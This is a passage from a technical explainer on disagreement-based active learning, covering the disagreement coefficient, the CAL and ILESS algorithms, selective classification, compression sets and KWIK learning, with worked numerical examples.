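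With more parameters, one small change can move mainly one part of the boundary and another change a different part. The region of disagreement contains the largest shift of each part, even though no single classifier makes all these shifts. Friedman shows that as r approaches zero, the ratio P(DIS(B(h*, r)))/r has a limit of at most 2m^(3/2), where m is the number of parameters. *A Note on Active Learning for Smooth Problems* (Mahalanabis, 2011) keeps most of the proof but replaces one step with an average over random directions, which lowers the bound to 2√π × m. For 100 parameters, Friedman's bound is 2,000 and Mahalanabis's is about 354, or about 252 in its sharpest form.

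The true maximum is at least 2m, as Friedman showed with a set of m separate intervals that have fixed centres and adjustable lengths. A classifier at distance r can have all of its error in any one interval, whose length can then grow or shrink by r. Each interval contributes 2r to the region of disagreement, for a total of 2mr. Friedman conjectured that the maximum is exactly 2m. A version of the theorem for boundaries with corners covers rectangles and many other polytopes.

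The number of parameters therefore controls the ratio near the target, but not at larger radii. An interval has two endpoints, so m = 2, and the limit is 2m = 4 whatever its width. But an interval that covers a thousandth of the inputs has θ = 1,000, because of the jump at r = 0.001. Friedman's conditions make θ finite but not necessarily small, which is enough to show, as he intended, that active learning eventually saves many labels.

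Some classes have smooth boundaries that no fixed number of parameters can describe. Wang (2011) proves upper and lower bounds on the coefficient for such boundaries when the density of the inputs is also close to smooth. If the boundary has only finitely many derivatives, the coefficient is smaller than 1/ε by a factor that is a power of ε, but it still grows without limit as ε shrinks.

### Halfspaces and heavy tails

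Halfspaces through the origin have an infinite star number in three or more dimensions. This can be seen with points placed on a circle in the horizontal plane at height 1, because planes through the origin cross that plane in straight lines, and such a line can separate any one of the points from the rest. If all the inputs lie on the circle, an unfavourable target has θ(ε) = 1/ε. But θ is at most π√d for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, and of order √d × log(1/ε) for log-concave inputs.

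Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, finds how far this good behaviour extends by using s-concave distributions. For negative s, a density p(x) is s-concave if the set where it is positive is convex and p(x)ˢ is a convex function on that set. Log-concave densities are the case s = 0. More negative values of s allow heavier tails, so inputs far from the centre are more common. For example, a density proportional to (1 + ‖x‖)^(−k) is s-concave with s = −1/k.

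The results apply to halfspaces in three or more dimensions with boundaries through the origin, under distributions with mean zero and identity covariance. The table shows how fast θ(ε) grows for the worst distribution of each kind, omitting factors that depend on d and s. A symmetric distribution has the same density at x and at −x.

| Range of s | Any distribution | Symmetric distributions |
|---|---|---|
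| above −1/(d + 1) | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| above −1/d, up to −1/(d + 1) | (1/ε)^((d − 2)/d) | log(1/ε) |
| −1/d or below | 1/ε | 1/ε |

The logarithmic entries are upper bounds, while Sharma proves matching lower bounds for the other entries. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.001, the three expressions are about 7, 250 and 1,000. The two thresholds are close together in this case, at s = −1/11 and s = −1/10.

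The threshold at −1/(d + 1) comes from the position of the mean, through which every boundary must pass. Below this threshold, a distant tail with almost no probability can pull the mean away from the bulk of the inputs. A boundary can then cut a small cap off the edge of the bulk, and different boundaries can cut off different caps. Many classifiers therefore have small errors in separate places, as in the single-point class. This does not happen in a symmetric distribution, because its mean stays at the centre.

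The threshold at −1/d has another cause, which symmetry does not remove. A halfspace through the mean depends only on an input's direction from the mean. At or below this threshold, even a symmetric density can concentrate these directions around many separate axes. Sharma constructs m such axes and, for each one, a halfspace that disagrees with the target almost entirely near that axis. The coefficient at ε = 2/m is then at least 3m/8.

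Heavy tails alone do not produce these worst cases. A density proportional to (1 + ‖x‖)^(−k) over the whole space has a finite variance only if k > d + 2, so s is above −1/(d + 2), which is inside the logarithmic range. The worst-case examples have tails that become lighter again far from the centre. All of the results assume the realizable case.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a cutoff. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* gives the first explicit limit on θ for such trees. For n data points and trees of height at most k,

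θ = O((ln n)ᵏ).

The proof requires that the data points fill a regular grid and that no root-to-leaf path of the tree tests the same feature twice.

An example with two features shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit square, the target labels everything 0, and each tree tests whether feature 1 is below a and then whether feature 2 is below b. The inputs that pass both tests form a box of area ab in the lower left corner. A point (u, v) belongs to some box of area at most r exactly when uv ≤ r. These points have a total area of r(1 + ln(1/r)), so the ratio of that area to r is 1 + ln(1/r), or about 7.9 at r = 0.1%. Each further feature adds another power of the logarithm. The paper's lower bound for grids grows as (ln n)^(k−1), so its upper bound is at most about one power of the logarithm too high.

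The limit is useful mainly for shallow trees. With a million data points, ln n is about 13.8. Without its constants, the formula gives about 190 for height 2 and 2,600 for height 3. At height 6 it exceeds a million, which is the most θ can be with that many points.

Both assumptions are necessary for a limit of this kind. If a path may test the same feature twice, a tree can isolate a thin slice of the data by checking that a feature is above one cutoff and below another. On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points, each slice at a fixed value of feature 1 contains 1% of the points, and the slices together cover the grid, so θ is at least 100. In general, for any n distinct points with D features, θ grows at least as fast as n^(1/D). Without the grid, θ can be as large as n even if no path repeats a feature, as in the previous section's example of points along a diagonal.

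The grid assumption is the harder one to meet, because the features of real data are usually correlated. The paper loosens it by letting the weights of the grid points vary between 1 and some maximum λ. But the points still have to fill the grid, so the result does not cover data in which many combinations of features never occur.

### Neural networks

For neural networks, the number of functions the architecture can express gives no useful limit on θ. Even a network with no hidden layer, which is a linear classifier, has an infinite star number when it has two or more input features.

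Spare units can make θ(ε) equal to 1/ε for a particular target, even in a network with one input. A rectified linear unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise returns the input unchanged. Three such units can together produce a narrow spike that is zero elsewhere. If a network can represent the target with three units left over, those three can flip the label in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of any input away from the boundary. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, almost every input is then contested at every radius.

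The spikes need large weights, so a limit on weight size would rule out the narrowest spikes, much as a minimum width does for intervals. Training may also never produce some spikes that the architecture can express, in which case the relevant hypothesis class is smaller than the set of all expressible functions.

Friedman's theorem for smooth classes does not apply to networks of rectified linear units. These units have a kink where the derivative jumps. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the network's function unchanged, so infinitely many parameter settings give the same classifier, and the theorem's conditions exclude this. Even if the theorem applied, its bound would allow a coefficient of about 2.5 billion for a network with a billion parameters, and so would limit the region of disagreement only for classifiers within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the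 target.

Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), instead bounds the number of labels that networks need. It reports active learning algorithms for neural networks with near-optimal label complexity. Part of the analysis uses a noise condition that limits how many inputs have nearly random labels. If the network may also abstain on uncertain inputs, at a controlled penalty, it needs exponentially fewer labels than in ordinary learning. These guarantees show that a rich class can still allow large reductions in the number of labels, but they do not determine how large θ is for the functions that training a given architecture on given data can reach.

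## How many labels does it take to resolve the disagreement?

CAL, the algorithm of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, takes unlabelled inputs one at a time and asks a person to label only the contested ones. For each input x, it does the following:

1. Check whether any two hypotheses in the version space give x different labels.
2. If so, request the label of x and discard every hypothesis that gives the other label.
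3. If not, record the label that all the surviving hypotheses give x.

When the inputs run out, CAL returns any surviving hypothesis.

Hsu (2010), in *Algorithms for Active Learning*, carries out step 1 without listing the version space, by trying to fit the labels so far twice, once with x labelled 1 and once with x labelled 0. The input x is contested exactly when both attempts succeed. For linear classifiers, each attempt is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

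In the realizable case, every label recorded in step 3 is correct, because the target never leaves the version space. The hypothesis that CAL returns after n inputs therefore fits all n correct labels, even though the person supplied only some of them. It has the same error guarantee as a hypothesis from passive learning, in which the person labels all n random inputs. The fewer inputs are contested when CAL reaches them, the fewer labels the person has to supply.

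### A thousand points on a line

Suppose there are 1,000 points on a line, and the target is a threshold with 500 points on each side. The points arrive in random order. At any stage, only the points between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1 are contested. A point below the threshold is therefore contested only if it is higher than all the earlier points below the threshold. The kth such point to arrive is the highest so far with probability 1/k, so the expected number of labels on this side is

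1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8.

The other side needs the same number, for a total of about 13.6. This is close to 2 ln 1,000, or 13.8.

Binary search needs only 10 labels. It always queries the middle contested point, so either label settles about half of the contested points. The 1,000 points allow 1,001 positions for the threshold, and 10 yes-or-no labels can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024. CAL needs a few more labels because it queries whichever contested point comes next, and that point usually divides the others unevenly. With a million points, CAL needs about 27 labels and binary search needs 20.

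Both methods choose each question only after receiving the previous answer. Cohn and colleagues also considered labelling in batches and recalculating the region of disagreement only between batches. Some labels in a batch are redundant because other labels in the same batch already determine them. In their test on rectangles, smaller batches gave lower error for the same number of labels, but the improvement diminished as the batch size approached one.

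### Halving the error

For other classes, the disagreement coefficient θ determines how quickly the labels reduce the error. *Binary Classification* (Jamieson, Cano and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof for a finite class H.

Suppose every surviving hypothesis is within distance r of the target. The region mass is then at most θr. Now take a survivor whose error is still above r/2. All its errors lie in the region of disagreement, so on a random contested input it errs with probability at least

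(r/2) / (θr) = 1/(2θ).

Each label from the region eliminates this hypothesis with at least that probability. The chance that it survives k labels is therefore at most (1 − 1/(2θ))ᵏ, which is less than e^(−k/(2θ)). The chance that any hypothesis with error above r/2 survives is at most |H| times as large. This is no more than δ if

k = 2θ ln(|H|/δ).

After k labels, every surviving hypothesis is within r/2 of the target, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same argument then applies with r/2 in place of r. Since errors are at most 1, log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough to bring every survivor within ε of the target.

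For the 1,000 points, θ = 2 and |H| = 1,001. Reaching an error of 0.1% takes 10 rounds. If we allow a total failure probability of 1% and divide it equally among the rounds, k is about 55, so the bound is about 550 labels, but CAL needs only about 14. The bound is useful for showing how the number of labels grows with θ and 1/ε, but it predicts the number itself poorly.

When H is infinite, the VC dimension d takes the place of ln |H|. Each round only has to bring the survivors' error on contested inputs below 1/(2θ). By the standard result for random labelled examples, this takes a number of labels of order θ(d log θ + log(1/δ)). Dividing δ among the rounds adds a small term, log log(1/ε). The full bound is therefore of order

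θ × (d log θ + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) × log(1/ε),

where θ means θ(ε).

Hsu derives a similar bound from the probability that CAL requests each label. After t inputs, every surviving hypothesis has error of order (d log t)/t, so the next input is contested with probability at most about θ times that error. Adding these probabilities over n inputs gives a total of order θd(log n)². Requests become rarer as inputs accumulate, as they do for thresholds, where the tth point is contested with probability about 2/t.

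### Comparison with passive learning

The table compares the bound for CAL with the standard one for passive learning, (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, when d = 10, ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%. It leaves out the constant factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| θ | Bound for CAL | Bound for passive learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 74,000 |
| 25 | 6,700 | 74,000 |
| 100 | 36,000 | 74,000 |
| 1,000 | 520,000 | 74,000 |

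With θ = 2, lowering ε from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the bound for CAL from 190 to about 390 and the bound for passive learning to about 140 million. If θ stays fixed as ε shrinks, CAL needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning. If θ(ε) grows like 1/ε, the bound for CAL is no better than the bound for passive learning. In the last row it is seven times worse, but CAL still never needs more labels than a passive learner given the same inputs, because it requests at most one label per input.

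CAL saves labels but still needs many unlabelled inputs. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives the number as order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, which is about as many as a passive learner would have to label. As the region of disagreement shrinks, CAL has to go through more inputs to find each one that falls inside it.

Any learner needs at least log₂ M labels in the worst case to distinguish M hypotheses, because each label has only two possible values. Hsu notes that for some distributions a class contains about (1/ε)ᵈ hypotheses that all differ from one another by more than ε. Any learner then needs on the order of d log(1/ε) labels. The bound for CAL is larger by a factor of about θ log θ.

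### When random choice wastes labels

For some problems, every learner needs many labels. In the single-point class with an all-negative target, every learner must check every document. The lecture notes *Active Learning* show that learning a straight line can take about 1/ε labels for the same reason when the inputs lie on a circle.

For other problems, CAL itself is inefficient because it treats all contested inputs alike. It requests a label whether one surviving hypothesis in a million disagrees with the rest or the survivors split evenly. For halfspaces through the origin, with inputs uniform on the sphere, θ is of order √d. Yet Hsu points out that there is always an input whose label would eliminate a constant fraction of the bad hypotheses, whatever the dimension. CAL therefore uses about √d times as many labels as necessary.

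Query by committee, which H. Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, avoids this loss. It draws two hypotheses at random from the version space and requests a label only if they disagree on the input, so it tends to skip inputs on which nearly all the remaining hypotheses agree. For these halfspaces it needs only about d log(1/ε) labels, which matches the lower bound.

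Dasgupta's splitting index measures how much disagreement one label can resolve when the input is well chosen. It is defined on finite collections of pairs of hypotheses, where the two hypotheses in each pair are more than ε apart. A label resolves a pair if it eliminates at least one of the two. An input splits a collection by a fraction ρ if either possible label would resolve at least that fraction of the pairs. The splitting index is the largest ρ for which a random input has probability at least τ of splitting any such collection by ρ.

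For thresholds, ρ can be 1/2. We can order the pairs by their lower thresholds and query the label of a point just above the middle one. If the label is 0, the target threshold is above the point, which resolves the lower half of the pairs. If the label is 1, it resolves the upper half, because the higher threshold in each of those pairs is above the point. For the single-point class, we can pair the all-negative hypothesis with each of its N rivals. A label of 0 on any input resolves only one pair, so ρ = 1/N.

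The number of labels needed is at least 1/ρ and at most about d/ρ, up to logarithmic factors. Each unlabelled input is a good question with probability τ, so the learner has to look through about 1/τ inputs to find one. A learner can sometimes use fewer labels by looking through more unlabelled inputs, but θ does not capture this trade-off. Hsu notes that Dasgupta's algorithm is computationally intractable in general, whereas CAL needs only the two attempts to fit the data.

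Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, construct a problem on which choosing inputs to label at random does badly. There are m shared inputs and m² private ones, and the target labels all of them 0. Each of m² rival hypotheses labels all the shared inputs 1, along with one private input of its own. A label of 0 on any shared input eliminates every rival, while a label on a private input eliminates only one.

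With m = 100, there are 10,100 inputs and 10,000 rivals. Each rival differs from the target on 101 inputs, a distance of 1%. Together the rivals make every input contested, so θ = 100. Only about one contested input in 101 is shared, so CAL needs about 100 labels on average before it finds one. A learner that chose a shared input first would need only one label. In general, θ equals m, which is about the square root of the number of inputs, and every method that samples evenly from the region of disagreement needs about m labels on average before it finds a shared input.

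Katz-Samuels and colleagues instead calculate how often to sample each input. In this example, they use half of the labels on the shared inputs and half on the private ones. Their bound on the number of labels is never worse than bounds based on θ, apart from logarithmic factors, and it allows for noisy labels. They also tested a practical version with linear classifiers on four image datasets, including 50,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 pictures of birds and planes. It needed far fewer labels than the disagreement-based methods they tested to match the accuracy of training on all the labels. However, most of the curves for the competing methods came from a single run, and the practical version used a simpler error estimate than the one in the proof.

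### Searching for a counterexample

When positive examples are rare, even choosing inputs well may not help, because nothing indicates where the positives are. If the concept is an interval that contains only a thousandth of the inputs, a person who searches for a positive example might find one much sooner than CAL would. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the example of a hate-speech filter. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but a web search quickly finds some.

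In a search query, the learner presents its version space, and the person either returns a counterexample, which is a correctly labelled input that every surviving hypothesis gets wrong, or reports that there is none. A counterexample lies outside the region of disagreement because the surviving hypotheses all agree on its label, so CAL would infer the wrong label without asking. It therefore shows that the hypothesis class is too small, which no label inside the region of disagreement can show.

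Suppose the learner in the tank example first considers only functions of brightness. Only one fits the training photographs, so no photograph is contested. A person searching for a mistake could return a photograph of a dark American tank. No function of brightness fits both this photograph and the training photographs, so the learner has to move to a larger class, such as all 16 functions of the two features.

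LARCH, an algorithm by Beygelzimer and colleagues, works through a sequence of increasingly complex classes. After each counterexample, it moves to the simplest class that fits all the labels so far and runs CAL there. If it finds no counterexample, it lowers the permitted error and runs CAL again, until the error is small enough.

For intervals, the sequence begins with a class containing only the all-negative hypothesis, so the first counterexample must be a positive input. The intervals that contain this input have a coefficient θ of at most 4, and the number of labels falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). For a target made of k separate intervals, the counterexamples include a positive input from each interval and a negative input from each gap between them, after which θ is at most 4k. LARCH makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 13 for three intervals and an error of 0.1%.

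The guarantee depends on the person correctly reporting that no counterexample exists. This is much harder than finding one, because the report covers every input on which the survivors agree. If the person overlooks a counterexample, LARCH may stop with a class that is still too small.

Rare positives increase the number of requests needed even more when a negative answer carries no information. In online advertising, for instance, a click shows interest, but no click may mean only that the person did not notice the advertisement. In *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026) study requests that return a label only for positive inputs, and then only with probability ω. They first discard hypotheses that label too many inputs 1. Any remaining hypothesis with many false positives must then also miss many true positives, so the positive labels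 can eliminate it. As few as one in 4θ contested inputs may be positive, so their bound is larger than the one for CAL by a factor of θ/ω.

### Noisy labels

A single wrong label can make CAL rule out every accurate hypothesis. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the target threshold is 0.5, and someone mislabels the point 0.2 as 1. CAL discards every threshold above 0.2 and never queries a higher point again. Every remaining hypothesis is wrong on at least 30% of the inputs.

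CAL also gives no sign that anything has gone wrong. It queries a label only when each possible answer fits at least one hypothesis in the version space, so no answer can eliminate them all. It therefore always returns a hypothesis that fits all its recorded labels, even if no hypothesis in H fits the true ones. Hsu calls the assumption of a perfect hypothesis "a self-fulfilling delusion in active learning". A passive learner can often detect the problem because no hypothesis fits all its labels.

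Let ν be the error of the best hypothesis in H, which is above zero when the labels are noisy or H is too simple. The aim is now to find a hypothesis with error at most ν + ε. A², the algorithm that Hanneke introduced θ to analyse, uses labels on random contested inputs to calculate upper and lower limits on the error of each remaining hypothesis. It discards a hypothesis only when the lower limit on its error is above the upper limit on another's. Once the region's mass has halved, A² starts again on the smaller region. Its label bound grows with θ², and Hsu reports that A² does need that many labels on some problems.

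Dasgupta, Hsu and Claire Monteleoni reduced θ² to θ in 2007. Their algorithm, which Jamieson and colleagues describe, keeps the labels it has inferred separate from the labels it has requested. For each new input, it trains one classifier with the input labelled 1 and another with it labelled 0. Both must fit all the inferred labels, but they may make mistakes on the requested ones. If one classifier makes many more mistakes than the other, the algorithm infers the label that belongs to the better classifier. If their errors are close, it requests the label. The number of requests is of order

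θd × (log²(1/ε) + ν²/ε²),

up to further logarithmic factors.

The noise term ν²/ε² matters most when ε is much smaller than ν. Halving ε then quadruples the number of labels, so the exponential saving disappears. Passive learning needs about dν/ε² labels, and the active learner needs about θν times as many. When ν = 5%, the active learner needs about a tenth as many labels as the passive learner if θ = 2, and about the same number if θ = 20.

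No active learner can remove the noise term in general. Hsu cites a lower bound of order dν²/ε² for the worst-case arrangement of the noise. To see why, suppose all the noise falls on a small set of inputs with probability about 2ν, where the labels are nearly coin flips. Two hypotheses that differ only there may have errors ε apart. To tell which is better, the learner must detect a bias of about ε/ν in the labels, which takes about (ν/ε)² labels. The lecture notes *Active Learning* add that active learners tend to query such inputs, because their queries soon fall mostly near the boundary, where noise is often greatest.

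Noise spread evenly over the inputs does much less harm. Suppose the person gives the wrong label 10% of the time, independently of the input. The best hypothesis has an error of 10%, and any hypothesis that differs from it on a fraction r of the inputs has an error 0.8r higher, so labels on the inputs where the two differ clearly show which is better. Katz-Samuels and colleagues quote a bound for such noise of order a²θd log(1/ε), where a is the largest ratio of a hypothesis's distance from the best one to its additional error. In this example, a is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so a² is about 1.6, and the number of labels again grows only with log(1/ε) if θ stays fixed.

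## What is guaranteed by answering only where all consistent hypotheses agree?

A learner can also use the region of disagreement to decide which inputs to answer. It abstains on inputs inside the region and gives every other input the label on which all consistent hypotheses agree. In the realizable case, this learner never gives a wrong answer, because the target is always one of the consistent hypotheses.

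This argument holds whether the inputs come from the training distribution P, any deployment distribution Q, or an opponent who picks them. The drawback is that the learner abstains on some inputs, and their share equals the region mass under the distribution that produces the inputs. In the tank example, the learner answers every photograph of the kinds it trained on, but it abstains on half of the photographs if all four patterns are equally common.

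A learner that always abstains also makes no mistakes, so the guarantee is useful only if the learner abstains rarely. Most of the theory is about how often it abstains.

### Selective classification

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between answering more inputs and making fewer mistakes. A selective classifier has a function f that labels inputs and a function g that determines whether it answers or abstains. Its coverage is the probability that it answers a random input, and its risk is its error rate on the inputs it answers.

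The consistent selective strategy (CSS) uses any consistent hypothesis as its classifier f and answers exactly when the input lies outside the region of disagreement, DIS(V). Its risk is zero and its coverage is 1 − P(DIS(V)). It can check whether an input lies in DIS(V) the same way CAL does.

No other rule with zero risk for every possible target can answer more inputs. If an input is contested, two hypotheses that fit all the training labels give it different labels, and either could be the target, so any answer would be wrong for at least one of them.

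Answering only when certain can mean abstaining on many inputs. In the single-point class, when 600 of the 1,000 inputs are known to have the label 0, CSS abstains on the other 400, even though a learner that always answered 0 would be wrong on at most one of the 1,000.

### The version space compression set

The disagreement coefficient θ gives one bound on how often CSS abstains, because the mass of the region of disagreement is at most θ times the largest error of any surviving hypothesis. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2015) instead uses the size of the version space compression set, which a learner can calculate from its own training data. This set is a smallest subset of the training examples that leaves the same version space as the whole training set.

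| Training data | Size of the compression set |
|---|---|
| Tank photographs, both matched kinds | 2 |
| Thresholds, labels of both kinds | 2 |
| Intervals, positives with negatives on both sides | 3 or 4 |
| Intervals, m different inputs, all negative | m |
| Single points, m different inputs, all negative | m |

For thresholds, the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest input labelled 1 determine which hypotheses are consistent, so the other examples add nothing. For intervals with no positive example, every negative example is needed, because without it a narrow interval around that input would be consistent with the rest.

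A small compression set implies a small region of disagreement. Suppose n of the m random training examples are enough to determine the version space. They also determine the region, and none of the other m − n examples can lie inside it, because the n examples already settle their labels. If a region has mass above ε, the chance that m − n random inputs all miss it is at most (1 − ε)^(m − n), which is at most e^(−ε(m − n)). There are at most (em/n)ⁿ ways to choose the n examples. Multiplying the two and setting the result equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

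P(DIS(V)) ≤ (n ln(em/n) + ln(1/δ)) / (m − n).

For thresholds with 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the limit on the region of disagreement is about 0.24% of the inputs. The actual region is the gap between two neighbouring examples, which covers about 0.02% of the inputs on average.

This version requires a value of n fixed in advance. When the learner finds n from the data, Wiener and colleagues prove a limit with larger constants:

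P(DIS(V)) ≤ (10n ln(em/n) + 4 ln(2/δ)) / m.

For the same thresholds this gives about 2.1%. When all m examples are needed, the limit is above 100% and says nothing.

The size of the compression set equals the number of labels that a teacher who knows the target must reveal to determine the labels of the training inputs, so it never exceeds the star number. For intervals of width at least 0.1, 22 examples are always enough, so after 10,000 examples CSS abstains on at most about 1.6% of inputs from P, whatever P is.

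Some classes with an infinite star number also have small compression sets when the inputs are favourable. Wiener and colleagues consider rectangles with k independent, continuously distributed features, where every rectangle in H contains at least a fraction λ of the inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the compression set has at most (8k/λ) ln(8k/δ) examples. With two features, λ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, this bound is about 1,180 examples, regardless of the size of the training set.

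Wiener and colleagues show that the size of the compression set and θ are always within a factor of about d of each other, apart from logarithmic factors. To see why a large θ forces a large compression set, suppose the training set has about 1/r examples for some radius r. The ball of radius r around the target has a region of disagreement with mass up to θr, so about θ of the examples fall inside it. For each of these examples, some hypothesis within r of the target gives the wrong label. That hypothesis has a fair chance of fitting all the other examples, and if it does, the compression set must include this example to rule it out.

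### Abstentions and CAL's requests

CSS abstains on an input exactly when CAL would request its label. If the region of disagreement has mass of about c/t after t inputs, for some constant c, CAL requests about c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) labels over m inputs, which grows only like c ln m.

Conversely, if CAL makes few requests, CSS must rarely abstain. The region of disagreement never grows as labels arrive, so its mass after m inputs is no more than its average mass up to then. On average, its mass is therefore at most the number of requests divided by m.

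El-Yaniv and Wiener first connected the two methods in 2012, and Wiener and colleagues give the full equivalence. Call a quantity polylogarithmic in m if it grows no faster than some fixed power of log m. Suppose the problem is realizable, H has finite VC dimension, and passive learning needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels to reach error ε, as it usually does. Then the following statements are all true or all false:

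- The number of labels CAL needs to bring every survivor's error down to ε is polylogarithmic in 1/ε.
- After m random labelled examples, the region mass is at most a polylogarithmic function of m, divided by m.
- θ(r) is polylogarithmic in 1/r.
- The size of the compression set is polylogarithmic in m.

All of these statements except the one about θ hold with probability at least 1 − δ and allow an extra factor of log(1/δ). Proving the statement about the region mass at the single confidence level 8/9 is enough. If passive learning needs fewer than order 1/ε labels, the last three statements are still equivalent and still imply that CAL saves labels, but CAL can also save labels when they are false.

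The equivalence concerns rates of growth, with H, P and the target fixed, and its constants can be very large. For example, a target interval that covers a thousandth of the inputs satisfies all four statements, because θ stays at 1,000 as r shrinks. But CSS still abstains on every new input until the first positive example arrives.

A limit that grows as a power of a logarithm can still be too large to be useful. For linear classifiers with k features, where the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions with independent features, the limit on the size of the compression set grows like (log m)^(k − 1). With a million examples, and leaving out the constant, the limit is about 190 examples for three features, 36,000 for five, and more than a million for seven, which gives no useful limit on abstentions. El-Yaniv and Wiener had shown that for some of these mixtures the number of label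 requests grows at least as fast as the square root of (log m)^(k − 1).

### Noisy labels and ILESS

When labels are noisy, a learner can guarantee that its answers match those of the best hypothesis in H, though not that they are correct. A selective classifier is pointwise-competitive if it gives the same label as the best hypothesis on every input it answers, so any mistake it makes there is one the best hypothesis also makes.

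El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, gave a method of this kind in 2011, known as LESS ("low-error selective strategy"). Their limit on its abstentions depends on θ, but also on an assumption about how much worse a hypothesis must perform as it moves away from the best one. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, removed that assumption with an improved version, ILESS. It works as follows:

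1. Find a hypothesis with the lowest error on the training examples.
2. Keep every hypothesis whose training error is within a certain margin of the lowest.
3. Answer an input only if all the hypotheses kept in step 2 agree on it.

The margin is wide enough to keep the best hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ. When the best hypothesis fits the training data almost perfectly, ILESS can use a much narrower margin than LESS. With d = 10, ten million noise-free examples and δ = 1%, the margin is about 0.03% for ILESS, compared with 2.3% for LESS.

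Let ν again be the error of the best hypothesis, and let A = 4d ln(16em/(dδ)). Gelbhart and El-Yaniv show that every hypothesis ILESS keeps is within distance

R₀ = 2ν + 11A/m + 6√(Aν/m)

of the best one. ILESS therefore abstains on at most θ(R₀) × R₀ of the inputs. With ν = 1% and the other numbers as before, R₀ is about 2.7%. If θ = 2, the limit on abstentions is about 5%, and if θ = 25, it is about 67%. More data can bring R₀ down only to 2ν, so the two limits can never fall below 4% and 50%.

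Some abstention is unavoidable. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct label is always 0, and H contains only two hypotheses. One assigns the label 1 only to the lowest 1% of inputs, and the other only to the highest 1%. Each is wrong on 1% of inputs, so they are equally good, and a pointwise-competitive classifier has to match both wherever it answers. It must therefore abstain on the 2% of inputs where they differ, however many labels it is trained on, even though θ is only 1.

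A better abstention rule cannot avoid the dependence on θ either. If a hypothesis at distance 1/m from the target disagrees with it on a given input, the two still give the same labels to all of m random training inputs about a third of the time. When they do and the labels contain no noise, the training data are the same whichever of the two is the target, so any method that is reliable for both has to abstain on that input. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv use this argument to prove that if some pointwise-competitive method abstains at a rate that falls like 1/m, up to polylogarithmic factors, then θ(r) must be polylogarithmic in 1/r.

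Running ILESS exactly is hard because testing an input requires finding the lowest training error among hypotheses that give that input the opposite label. For many hypothesis classes, minimizing training error is difficult even without this restriction, and Gelbhart and El-Yaniv suggest using heuristics to approximate the solution.

### Inputs that an opponent chooses

All these limits on abstention assume that new inputs are drawn at random from P. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework, which does not make this assumption. It is intended for problems such as reinforcement learning, where the learner's own actions affect which inputs it receives next.

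In KWIK learning, inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an opponent may choose. The learner either predicts the label or outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"), in which case it is shown the correct label. It must never predict wrongly and may output ⊥ only a limited number of times. The framework also allows numerical predictions, which only have to be within ε of the truth, and a small probability δ of failure.

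For a finite class H, a KWIK learner can maintain the version space and output ⊥ (abstain) whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree on an input. Each label it then receives eliminates at least one hypothesis. The target is never eliminated, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

A learner that may make mistakes can do much better. The halving algorithm predicts the label that most of the surviving hypotheses give. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of them are eliminated, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. The KWIK learner cannot rely on eliminating half the hypotheses each time, because it has to abstain even when only one disagrees with the rest, and the label then usually eliminates only that one.

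*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives an example in which the KWIK learner needs all |H| − 1 abstentions. Suppose a lock opens with one code of n binary digits, and H contains one hypothesis for each of the 2ⁿ possible codes. An opponent can present the wrong codes first, and the learner has to abstain on each until only one code is left. With n = 20, it abstains 1,048,575 times. Halving predicts that each code will fail, and its first mistake reveals the right one.

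Thresholds fare just as badly, despite their small θ. Suppose there are 1,000 points on a line, the target labels them all 0, and an opponent presents them from left to right. The consistent hypotheses disagree on each point when it arrives, because the threshold could lie just below it, so the learner abstains 1,000 times. CAL needs only about 14 labels when the points arrive in random order and the threshold is in the middle. Halving makes at most 9 mistakes, regardless of the order in which the points arrive.

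On a continuous line, the number of abstentions has no limit, because an opponent can always present another point between the highest known 0 and the threshold. The same is true for linear classifiers and neural networks with real-valued inputs, because they can represent these thresholds. The number is limited if the learner knows that no input comes within a distance γ of the threshold. Each abstention then rules out a stretch of at least 2γ, so there can be only about 1/(2γ) abstentions on a line of length 1.

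Some numerical problems are much easier. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of d features, with no constant term and no noise. Once the learner knows the outputs for several inputs, it can calculate the output for any weighted sum of them. It has to abstain only when a new input is not such a sum, which can happen at most d times.

### The limits of KWIK learning

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered KWIK learning as a way for an AI system to notice when its training data leave a classification undetermined and ask a person about it. The method appealed to them because it doesn't require later inputs to resemble the training inputs and asks only a limited number of questions. They also wanted a guarantee that the system would make no significant mistakes, since a single one could be very harmful.

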